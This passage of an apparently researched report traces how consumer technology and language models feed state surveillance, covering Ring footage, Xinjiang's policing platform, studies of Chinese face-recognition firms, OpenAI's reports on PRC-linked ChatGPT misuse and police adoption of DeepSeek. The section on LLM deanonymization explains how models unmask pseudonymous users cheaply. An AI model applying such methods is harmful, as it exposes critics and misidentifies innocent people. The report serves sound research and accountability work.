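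As with Clearview, the contracts don't show whether or how often ICE uses these searches for repression, for instance to find everyone who attended a mosque or a protest. The US intelligence agencies published their first report on buying commercial data in September 2026, so outsiders may soon know more about how those agencies use such data than about how federal law enforcement does. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement.

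### Footage from home cameras

Doorbell cameras supply police with recordings. Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, stores its customers' videos on its own servers, so police can ask either the customer or the company for them. From 2021, officers could post public requests for footage in Ring's Neighbors app. Ring withdrew that tool in January 2024 but introduced a similar one, Community Requests, in 2025 with Axon, which makes police body cameras and evidence software. An officer specifies a place and a time, and Ring users nearby can send video or ignore the request.

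Police can get Ring footage without the owner's consent by serving a warrant on the company. Ring can also release footage in an emergency, and Amazon told Senator Ed Markey in 2022 that it had done so 11 times that year without the owner's consent.

In October 2025, Ring also announced a partnership with Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates for many American police forces. The two companies cancelled the plan in February 2026, before any customer's video had been shared under it, but Ring kept Community Requests. Ring said the project would take more time and resources than expected. It had also just faced a public backlash over a Super Bowl advertisement for a feature that searches neighbours' cameras for lost dogs. Many viewers could imagine the same network being used to search for people.

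Police have long asked shopkeepers and neighbours for recordings. Ring lets them ask everyone in an area at once, and it has put cameras where there were none before. Passers-by have not agreed to be filmed or to have the footage shared. It is well documented that police receive this footage, but not that they use it for repression, and most requests probably concern ordinary crimes such as burglary.

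In 2023 the FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private recordings and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. The case did not involve any transfer of those algorithms to police.

### Did recommenders become predictive policing?

Recommendation feeds could have supplied methods for predictive policing. A recommender predicts what a person will do next from what similar people have done, and police might want to predict crime the same way. The most obvious candidate for such borrowing is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the central police system in Xinjiang. In 2016, the state-owned military contractor behind it announced that it would build software to flag unusual behaviour and predict terrorism.

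Human Rights Watch had the system's phone app reverse-engineered and found much simpler logic. The system collects data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and records of parcel deliveries. Officials add more during compulsory home visits, including people's blood type and religious practice. The system then applies rules, many of which seem to have the form "if a, then b". Human Rights Watch lists 36 types of people flagged for special attention under these rules, including people who have stopped using a smartphone, who seldom use their front door, or who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm".

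If someone fits a rule, the platform sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. The official questions the person and fills in a form, recording among other things whether the person uses any of 51 suspicious internet tools, such as WhatsApp, and whether they seem suspicious and need further investigation. Other officials may then decide whether to detain the person, apparently without involving a prosecutor or a court.

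Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. The platform had flagged most of them for their relationships, communications or travel. One woman had received four calls from a foreign number that belonged to her sister. The list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10% of cases, but even these entries contain no allegation of planning or supporting violence.

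A recommender would instead learn from past outcomes which combinations of behaviour matter, so nobody would have to write a rule that avoiding the front door is suspicious. But it would need far better feedback than the police have. A video app gets feedback on its guesses within seconds, millions of times a day. Police in Xinjiang have few confirmed plots to learn from, and a model trained on past detentions would mostly predict whom officials choose to detain.

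There is no documented link between the platform and a commercial recommender. The only known consumer technology in the app is Baidu's map function, apart from the disputed Face++ code. A link could still exist, because Human Rights Watch examined the app but not the central system, and it is unclear whether that system uses more advanced analysis. In 2017, the contractor set up a laboratory with the Xinjiang police to study how people interact, using data from phones and checkpoints. Methods from commercial feeds could be useful in that research, but this is speculation.

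American predictive policing doesn't support the claim either. PredPol, one of its best-known products, forecast where crimes would happen by adapting a model of earthquake aftershocks to police records. Recommenders and police software share some general statistical methods, but weather forecasting and insurance use them too.

Prediction may not have mattered much in Xinjiang. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that arrest quotas had led officials to detain people at random, including drunkards and people they considered lazy. A more accurate algorithm would not have protected them. The official said that officials later rarely marked anyone as suspicious, and completed their missions by asking leading questions and filling in the form.

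## How common is this path, and does it also run from the state to the consumer?

Nobody has counted how many consumer products have gone on to serve police surveillance. The largest study of the general pattern traces computer vision research into patents, but it doesn't separate police uses from commercial ones. The best statistical evidence on companies is about the opposite direction, from police work to commercial products. Chinese face recognition firms that worked for police with many cameras went on to release more commercial software than firms that worked for police with few.

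### From research papers to patents

For their patent study, Kalluri and colleagues used existing databases to find the patents that cite papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. A manual check found that more than 99% of the recorded links were genuine, but that about a fifth of all real links were missing from the records.

A team of six read 100 papers from 2010 onwards and 100 patents that cite them. They sorted the documents by the most personal kind of data each one's technology can extract.

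| Data about | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal matters, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows together cover 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents, all of which enable someone to extract data about people. Nature Asia gives the same figures for the version that *Nature* published in 2025. None of the 200 documents guaranteed that people would keep full control of the data about them.

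The team could not read all 23,000 patents, so it searched them for 57 words and phrases, such as "surveillance", "face" and "prisoner". It counted any patent containing at least one of these as a surveillance patent. Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by surveillance patents rose from 50% of the 664 papers from the 1990s to 79% of the 2,327 from the 2010s.

The number of papers cited in surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold. Most of this growth came from an overall increase in patenting, since the number would still have risen 3.5-fold if the share had stayed at 50%.

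The pattern extends beyond a few specialised laboratories. Among institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries. The pattern also held for subfields that seem unrelated to surveillance, such as computer graphics.

### Problems with the patent count

Some of the search words are ordinary, such as "hand", "office", "man" and "street", so a patent for a fruit-sorting machine might count because it contains the phrase "on the other hand". The team tested each word by reading ten random patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store". But ten patents is a small sample. A word that misleads in a quarter of cases would still have about a 6% chance of showing no errors in ten patents.

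The keyword search also misses relevant patents. Kalluri and colleagues describe a paper on classifying objects that never mentions humans in its text, although tiny print in a figure lists "person sitting" among the objects. Kalluri's co-author Myra Cheng argued in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that such language makes it easier to ignore what a method will do to people. It also makes a keyword search less reliable. The search marked about 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, just under half, whereas the readers found data about people in 86% of their sample, so the total may well be too low by the study's broad definition.

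The 79% needs care for another reason, which is that a single surveillance patent is enough for a paper to count. Suppose each patent has a 48% chance of containing one of the words, independently of the others. A paper with two citing patents then has a 73% chance of being counted, and one with three has an 86% chance. The share could therefore rise simply because papers attract more patents. (Older papers have had longer to collect citations, which works the other way.)

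The main difficulty is the study's broad definition of surveillance, which includes extracting data about people. A car that brakes for pedestrians does this, as does a phone app that adds cat ears to a selfie. The search words include "advertisement", "purchase" and "recommend", which probably bring in many patents for consumer products. Even a perfect count under this definition would therefore not show how often technology passes from consumer products to the police.

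According to Nature Asia, the sociologist Jathan Sadowski went further in a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the study, writing that the results reveal close ties between academic research and surveillance by armies, police and companies. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says more cautiously that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance technologies. The evidence supports the cautious version, because computer vision is mostly about people and so most of the field is useful for surveillance.

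### Police cameras and commercial software

Three economics papers on China track companies rather than citations. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether access to police data helps a face recognition firm develop products for other customers. They identified 7,837 Chinese firms in the industry and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

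Only 1,095 of the firms, or 14%, had won a government contract. This is the nearest thing to a base rate for the industry, and is lower than one might expect from the histories of its most famous companies. It may be somewhat too low, because a firm that sells to the police through an integrator might not appear in the contract records. Most of the 1,095 won their first contract from the police or another public security agency.

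The researchers measured what the firms produced using a government register of new software. The register seems fairly complete, since it contained all 103 releases listed in Megvii's Hong Kong prospectus. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest into software for government, commercial customers or general use.

It isn't enough to compare a firm's output before and after a police contract, because the contract also brings money, reputation and useful contacts. The authors therefore compared two groups of firms that had all won police contracts. A contract counted as data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median area, and as data-scarce otherwise. The estimate is the difference between two changes:

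effect = (change in output after a data-rich contract) − (change in output after a data-scarce contract)

Economists call this comparison of periods, firms and types of contract a triple-differences design. It should cancel out the benefits that come with any police contract.

| Extra products within three years of a data-rich contract | Number | Increase on earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 1.9 | 20.2% |
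| Government software | 2.9 | 51.9% |

The estimate for commercial software is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Firms with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 additional commercial products over the same period. Winning a police contract of any kind was therefore associated with a larger increase than the extra data was, although it's harder to say how much of the larger increase the contract caused.

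Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than the comparison firms, so the result could reflect better firms winning better contracts. But the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts, and the result held after controls for age, capital and earlier output. It also held without Beijing and Shanghai, and among firms working outside their home province, where they were less likely to have connections in government.

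Sorting errors could also explain the commercial effect. The neural network identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time, so it may have classified some new government software as commercial. But it would have had to misclassify about 40% of the new government products to produce the whole effect, which seems unlikely because it was reportedly very accurate on government software.

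It is less certain that data caused the difference. The paper counts cameras, not the files a company received or kept. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in the north-east, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images, but a company can build such a system without keeping copies of the images. To support its explanation, the paper quotes the founder of a leading Chinese AI company, who said in 2019 that "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

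Cheng (2025), a study of the Chinese state's roles as investor, regulator and customer, disputes the idea that the country's AI companies have unrestricted access to state data. It found that there are legal and institutional limits on sharing, and that companies often have reasons to prefer data from elsewhere. Cheng's findings and those of Beraja and colleagues can both be right, because a company might have to leave the video on police servers but keep a model it improved there, or just what its engineers learned about handling huge collections of video. Beraja and colleagues say their method can't distinguish shared data from shared algorithms.

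Their results also concern commercial software, which is a broader category than consumer software. One of their examples is a visual recognition system for shops. A shopkeeper who uses police-tested software to track customers has bought another surveillance product rather than a consumer product such as a face filter.

### Protests and police purchases

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police in China bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. The study combined the contract records with 9,267 news reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, preceded an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations.

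Economic change might cause both the protests and the purchases, so the study used weather to help separate the two. A thunderstorm can keep people from protesting, but it doesn't usually affect whether police buy face recognition. If purchases also follow the part of unrest that weather predicts, unrest is more likely to be the cause. Measured this way, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, so the method worked only when the study combined it with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day.

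Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying face recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. These changes suggest that police meant to use the software rather than just show that they were doing something.

The authors then tested whether the purchases reduced later unrest. They couldn't simply compare places with more and less face recognition, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Instead, they looked at how strongly places reacted to conditions that favour protest. All quantities are in standard deviations, and the rest of the equation accounts for lasting differences between places and periods:

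unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A + other terms

Here W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and A is how much face recognition the police already have, compared with the average. Favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92 when police have an average amount of face recognition, and by 0.69, a quarter less, when they have one standard deviation more.

That quarter is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from almost no reduction to about a half. The effect was stronger where police had also bought cameras, but cameras alone had no clear effect. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect either, so the result is less likely to reflect merely how modern a local government was. The data on unrest came from news reports, so better censorship could look like fewer protests. The authors argue against this because the results were similar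 for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

This is some of the best evidence that face recognition serves repression on a large scale, not only in individual cases such as Glukhin's. It measures the effect on crowds, though, and does not show whether police arrested people or the cameras frightened them into staying at home.

According to the last part of the paper, a firm released about ten more products within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were commercial. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, but from a very low level, as the paper records only 176 export deals in the whole industry. Firms without contracts didn't seem to suffer.

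Some of this may have little to do with politics or police data. Police contracts led to almost ten more products than other public contracts in the same areas of unrest. After the authors controlled for the firm's size and the contract's value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. They consider that comparison too strict because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. In a version that used weather to predict unrest, the difference was also about four but was statistically significant.

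The paper describes repression and innovation as reinforcing each other, but it doesn't conclude that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### Who buys it abroad

Governments that have no surveillance industry at home can import the technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries do, and that its lead is larger than in other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and more likely to get it from China. They are especially likely to buy from China after domestic unrest, much as Chinese police are more likely to buy surveillance AI after unrest.

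An earlier version of the trade paper found no similar pattern in China's exports of other advanced technologies, or in AI exports from the United States. Such governments therefore seem to be attracted to Chinese surveillance AI in particular, rather than simply buying whatever China sells. The reason could be price, a willingness to sell to anybody, or long experience with a demanding police customer, but the trade pattern alone can't show which.

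The imports also coincide with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. According to the summary published with a commentary by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, China's exports of face recognition "are eroding democratic institutions". The trade data don't establish that the exports cause the decline. A government that is already dismantling its courts and elections has good reason to buy cameras, so the decline may explain the purchase. The weather method in *AI-tocracy* provides stronger evidence that face recognition reduces unrest, but only within China.

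### One model, two products

Companies can serve consumers and police together because of economies of scope, which exist when one company can make two products for less than two companies would spend making one each. In a 2020 working paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found evidence of such economies in Chinese face recognition, where a company can use the same data for several products.

Suppose it costs 60 million yuan to collect faces and train a good recognition model. Turning the model into phone-unlocking software costs another 20 million, and turning it into a police search system costs 30 million. If two companies each made one of these products, they would spend 80 million and 90 million, or 170 million in total. One company making both would spend 110 million, because it would pay for the model only once.

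The saving depends on how much the products can share. If the law kept the company from reusing half of the work on the model, making both products would cost 140 million and the saving would fall from 60 to 30 million. Cheng's findings on data sharing therefore matter for the size of the effect. The products can also compete for staff, since an engineer working on police software isn't improving a phone. Beraja and colleagues allow for this in their economic model, where both kinds of software use the same data but each needs its own staff. They found that the benefits of sharing outweighed the competition for staff.

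Who would have paid for the model determines whether state surveillance depends on consumer products or the other way around. In the table, costs stay the same and only the amounts customers are willing to pay change. All figures are in millions of yuan.

| Account | Phone makers would pay | Police would pay | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer to state | 100 | 50 | Phone makers cover the model, and the police get a system they could not have funded alone |
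| State to consumer | 40 | 120 | The police cover the model, and phone makers get software they could not have funded alone |
| Joint growth | 65 | 70 | Neither can fund its product alone, but together they pay for both |
| No dependence | 100 | 120 | Each could fund its product alone, and sharing only saves money |

The company saves 60 million in every row, so proof that a phone and a police camera use the same model doesn't show that either depended on the other. In the last row, closing the phone business would not stop the police system.

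### Which account fits?

Different cases fit different accounts. The trade in phone locations is the clearest example of data moving from consumer products to the state. Advertisers and apps had already paid to collect the data, so supplying another copy to an immigration agency cost little. Clearview's gallery is similar, because the company copied photos that social networks and their users had already put online.

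In the Chinese face recognition industry, the consumer and state businesses seem to have grown together. Firms that went on to work for the police had released an average of 9.4 commercial products and 7.8 government products before their first contract. Police contracts can't have led to those commercial products, although they seem to have helped with later ones. The early government products suggest that many firms were aiming at both markets from the start. Megvii and SenseTime fit this pattern, as each sold to both phone makers and police within a short period.

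CloudWalk, another Chinese company, also advertises its consumer and security work together. *Imagining machine vision*, a study of how such companies present themselves, describes a promotional video in which a couple wake up and use a face scan to log in to their personal recommendations. The narrator then lists finance, security, transport and education among the company's fields. The video doesn't show which customers paid for the technology.

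The state-to-consumer path has the strongest statistical support of the three accounts, partly because researchers have tested it and not the reverse. None of the three economics papers measures whether consumer data improve police software. A test could copy the design of *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, comparing firms that won a phone or app contract with many users to firms that won one with few, and counting the police products each group later released. If the first group released more, and the groups had not differed beforehand, that would be good evidence for the consumer-to-state path. If both this test and the original found an effect, joint growth would be the better explanation.

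A sudden change in one market would also help show whether police products depend on consumer data. For example, a privacy law might stop apps from storing users' face data but exempt the police. If police software then improved more slowly at the firms that had relied most on app data, those firms' police products must have depended on it. If the pace didn't change, the police probably had enough data of their own. Researchers would have to measure accuracy as well as count products, because a company can release many versions of an inaccurate program.

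For a single company, internal records would be more useful than statistics. Training logs can show which photos went into which version of a model, and accounts can show which customers paid for it. The FTC obtained this kind of detail about Everalbum's four training sets. For Chinese companies, outsiders mostly have prospectuses, procurement notices and the software register, which record what a company sold but rarely what data it trained its models on. Police contracts could provide some of the missing information if they state whether the supplier may keep the data or the improved model after the work ends.

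## Are general-purpose language models being used for surveillance?

Chinese police forces and prisons say they use general-purpose language models, and people who seem to work for China's security agencies have used ChatGPT. The evidence is strongest for office work, such as drafting proposals and editing reports. It is weaker for using the models to monitor people directly, partly because an agency can run a downloaded model on its own computers, where outsiders can't see how it is used.

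### What a language model adds

Monitoring social media used to take either many readers or classifiers like those Tencent and Baidu sell, which engineers have to retrain for each new topic. A language model needs only an instruction in ordinary words, such as "list every post that announces a demonstration, with the time and place." It can also translate the posts and summarise them for a superior. Human analysts could do all of this, but hiring enough of them to read every post would cost too much.

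Vision-language models, which handle pictures as well as text, do something similar for video. One common type learns from captioned pictures to give an image and its description similar embeddings. Software can then search footage by comparing embeddings, as in a face search, but the officer types a description instead of supplying a photo. Security Today's *China is building the world’s largest AI-powered surveillance system* gives "woman in a red hat" as an example of a query that works with recent Chinese products. This kind of search doesn't require a gallery or a name, so police can use it to find someone when they know only what the person was wearing.

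A manager at the Chinese camera maker Hikvision told the Financial Times that police no longer need to review footage manually, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, though this is a supplier's description of its own product. The purchasing documents the newspaper found describe more modest systems. One from Yaodu, in Sichuan province, was for about 175 high-definition cameras with smart video analysis, and police in the city of Datong listed cameras that recognise gender, posture and clothing. Older classifiers can recognise clothing too, so these documents don't prove that police are buying language models.

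China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since the summer of 2026, requires the deletion and reporting of content that undermines ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) found that the language models they tested would still write hate speech on request in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. They conclude that AI is worse at policing these languages than many people assume.

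### Finding the person behind an account

People who post under a pseudonym often reveal small facts about themselves over the years, such as a former employer, a home town or an unusual hobby. A language model can collect these facts and search for someone who fits them all. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well this works. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a description of each user to a model with web search. The model identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

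These users were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. The model found between 25% and 52% of the users in two smaller sets from Reddit. The researchers also tried it on partly redacted interviews with scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, it seemed to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

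Another experiment compared language models with an older statistical method at matching forum accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. The researchers set both to skip uncertain matches so that 99% of their guesses would be right. At that standard, the older method found 0.1% of the matches and the language models found 45.1%. On a harder task, linking accounts across Reddit's film communities, the language models found only 2.8%. Both tests assumed that every account had a match in the set, which police could not count on.

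If a government tried to unmask 10,000 anonymous critics and did as well as the researchers did with Hacker News, it would spend between $10,000 and $40,000, identify about 6,700 people correctly and accuse about 740 others of posts they had not written. Lermen and colleagues expect a lower success rate for people who protect their anonymity, but see no reason for wrong guesses to become more common. The government could discard many of the errors by checking each answer, but if it sent officers to people's homes without checking, it would frighten hundreds who had nothing to do with the posts.

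The models use the same clues as a skilled investigator but cost less. States could always unmask a prominent dissident, but less prominent critics were protected mainly by the hours of work needed to identify them. The study shows that this protection has weakened, but not that any police force has exploited the change. It covered only text. Photographs can contain further clues, such as a shop sign or a road marking, that a vision-language model may be able to read.

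### What OpenAI found in its users' chats

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, bans accounts it catches helping with surveillance or covert propaganda, and publishes some of the cases. It can see what these users typed and what ChatGPT answered, but not what they did afterwards on their own computers.

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes a group of accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote in Chinese and were active during Chinese business hours. They asked ChatGPT to write sales descriptions of a tool for monitoring social media, and one user asked ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run the tool. The code most often referred to Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released for anyone to download, as the model that would analyse posts and write text.

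OpenAI observed all of that directly, but its account of the tool's purpose relies on the users' own descriptions. The users wrote that the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. They also claimed that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify these descriptions and did not know whether, how or where anyone had run the code.

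It is documented that the tool's developers wrote code to use Llama for surveillance. Somebody also debugged the tool, which suggests that it existed beyond its sales pitch, and it is reasonable to infer that the developers ran the code. The sales pitch itself is weak evidence of what the tool could do.

Running the model would not have required much equipment, because it fits on a good laptop. Its eight billion parameters (the "8B" in its name) take up about four gigabytes if compressed to half a byte each. The code loaded it with Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own machine, so Meta would have had no way of noticing.

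OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) added two proposals. One user, probably connected to a government entity, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and alert officials when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. Another user asked for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan platforms such as X and TikTok for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content.

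Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a Chinese government entity had used either system. It is unclear whether the Uyghur warning system would have contained a language model, since an ordinary database can compare bookings with police records. Singling out travellers because they are Uyghur would be repressive with either technology.

Other users tried to investigate particular critics. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answers.

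The most detailed case is a ChatGPT account that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) links to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* goes slightly further and calls the user a law enforcement official. The user had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to silence critics in China and abroad. One report claimed that 300 people worked on such operations in the user's province alone. The user also mentioned more than 100 tactics, including filing false complaints about dissidents' social media accounts. In one case, operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements were illegal. In another, a young woman in China was under arrest on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

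OpenAI could check some of these claims against public posts. The user described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photos for the dissident Jie Lijian, and false reports of his death did circulate in August 2023. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused the user's request for help planning a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found a hashtag from the report on several platforms, but hardly anyone had engaged with the posts.

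The user's reports also mentioned using AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly with models that ran on the teams' own computers. According to one report, teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. If true, this case comes closest to showing a police force using general-purpose models for repression. But "experimented" doesn't suggest routine use, and the fake obituary shows that the harassment began before either language model existed.

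The next report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), is mostly about propaganda, but some of the users it describes also asked ChatGPT for a concept for a surveillance system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send out warnings. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not explain how to collect it. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish where they worked.

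OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts over covert influence operations in August 2026 (Paganini, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, 2026) and again in October (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that had misused its Claude models from December 2025 (Human Rights in China, *HRIC Digital Rights Report*, 2026).

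These cases are a skewed sample. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so its Chinese users have to get around the block, and a police force with a good local model has little reason to do so. OpenAI calls its October 2025 findings "a limited snapshot" that points to individual users rather than institutions. The company also competes with the developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek and promotes its own products as "democratic AI", so it has an interest in publicising the misuse of rival models. Outsiders can't examine the chats, though OpenAI's interest is no reason to think it invented them.

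### Police announcements and purchases

Chinese agencies have been fairly open about adopting DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out in January 2025. In February, the company's home city, Hangzhou, announced that it was using R1 to help process data in its City Brain, a system that combines information from across the city. Ryan and colleagues found that many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan, a county in the north-western province of Gansu, said in February that their platform could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" using data from video cameras and other sensors.

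Other parts of the justice system followed. In March 2025, the prison administration of Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners from their communication records, family backgrounds and risk assessments. Shanghai's prosecutors added DeepSeek to their case-handling software the same month. A prosecutor who disagrees with the software's recommendation to prosecute has to explain why and fill in an approval form.

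Announcements like these are weaker evidence than contracts. Ryan and colleagues describe generative AI in city surveillance as still at a relatively early stage. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that most police applications were pilots and that officers mostly used DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents. Its source for how officers used DeepSeek is a 2024 book, which can't describe what police did with it in 2025. Still, the account fits OpenAI's cases, in which users mostly wanted help with paperwork.

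The clearest procurement records are military. Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents, all from a six-month period, in which the Chinese armed forces asked for tools based on DeepSeek. A US congressional report of November 2026 cites records of the military seeking servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). These records show that a security agency can easily order a system built around a free model, but they aren't evidence of police surveillance. The main evidence that police use Qwen is the unconfirmed claim in the February 2026 ChatGPT case.

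A planning document from Xiamen, a city in south-east China, gives a better idea of what local governments want. It lists more than 100 possible uses of AI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most are innocuous, such as catching errors in paperwork or helping teachers grade assignments, but several would serve surveillance. A few entries recommend DeepSeek. Each gives contact details, presumably so that companies can offer to build the system, which suggests many of these systems did not exist yet.

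Specialised suppliers are also adding language models to their police products. iFlytek, whose models already serve Chinese courts, says its software can infer when a caller is describing a crime indirectly, without relying on keywords. In The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream*, the head of iFlytek's police business also calls police reports particularly valuable input for the company, so data may be passing from the state to the company here too.

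In the United States, ICE's purchase of Tangles is documented, but the purchase doesn't show that a general-purpose language model reads the posts the software collects. Such a model could be hard to detect from outside. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese downloadable models were widely used across the American economy but much of this use was hard to track. If businesses don't always know which model is in a product they have bought, a contract for police software may not identify the model.

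### How quickly states adopt the models

Consumer face recognition took years to reach the police. The dates for language models are much closer together.

| Product | Public release | Early evidence of state or security use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 2012 | Megvii launches products for cities, November 2015 | About three years |
| FindFace | 2016 | NtechLab says its software helped police at the football World Cup, 2018 | About two years |
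| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | OpenAI reports code for a monitoring tool, February 2025 | Seven months at most, if anyone ran it |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | City and police announcements, February 2025 | Weeks |

Language models need less adaptation for surveillance than earlier systems did. They can read posts about a protest without the sorted photos or recorded voices that those systems needed, and most of the posts are already public.

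But the table exaggerates the change. The first two rows show when a company had a product for cities or police, while the last two rely on computer code and announcements. Weiyuan's police might have connected DeepSeek to their platform in an afternoon and hardly used it since. They also had a reason to announce it, because DeepSeek's success counts as a political achievement in China, as Cheung and Lau note.

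The length of the delay also depends on the starting point. The police announcements came more than two years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shanghai's prosecutors had already begun training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023, according to Ryan and colleagues.

Much of the remaining work, such as connecting cameras and combining records, is as slow as it was for face recognition. The Decoder reports that the current camera upgrades follow a 2024 directive from the minister of public security, and that some agencies are keeping their old cameras and replacing only the computers behind them. Nine months after R1's release, most police uses of DeepSeek were still pilots. The time from public release to a first trial has probably fallen from years to weeks or months, but there is too little evidence to say whether the time to routine use has also fallen.

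## Would controls on who buys, and for what purpose, have caught these cases?

Export controls aimed at particular customers would have caught few of these cases, because the company and the police force were usually in the same country. Such controls could have kept American computers and software from the police in Xinjiang, but the US government acted about four years after those police signed contracts for their new surveillance system. Laws on what police may do in their own country cover more of the cases, but only where a government is willing to limit its own powers.

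### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, maintains the Entity List. A committee of officials from several departments decides which organisations go on it. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Bureau's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). To add an organisation, it must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or that there is a significant risk it will, so in principle the committee can act before anyone is harmed.

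Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation anything covered by US export rules. These rules apply to goods shipped from the United States and some goods made elsewhere with American parts or technology. In June 2026, for example, the bureau fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its German subsidiaries had used American equipment to make sensors and software, then supplied them to Huawei without a licence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes the case in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The rules mostly exclude published research, so a listed company can still read a paper on face recognition and use the method.

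### The October 2019 decision

On October 9, 2019, the bureau added 28 Chinese organisations to the list. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang (the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college). The other eight were companies, including Megvii, SenseTime, iFlytek, the face recognition company Yitu, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The US bureau said the police bodies were carrying out a campaign of repression and mass arbitrary detention against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, and that the companies were enabling it.

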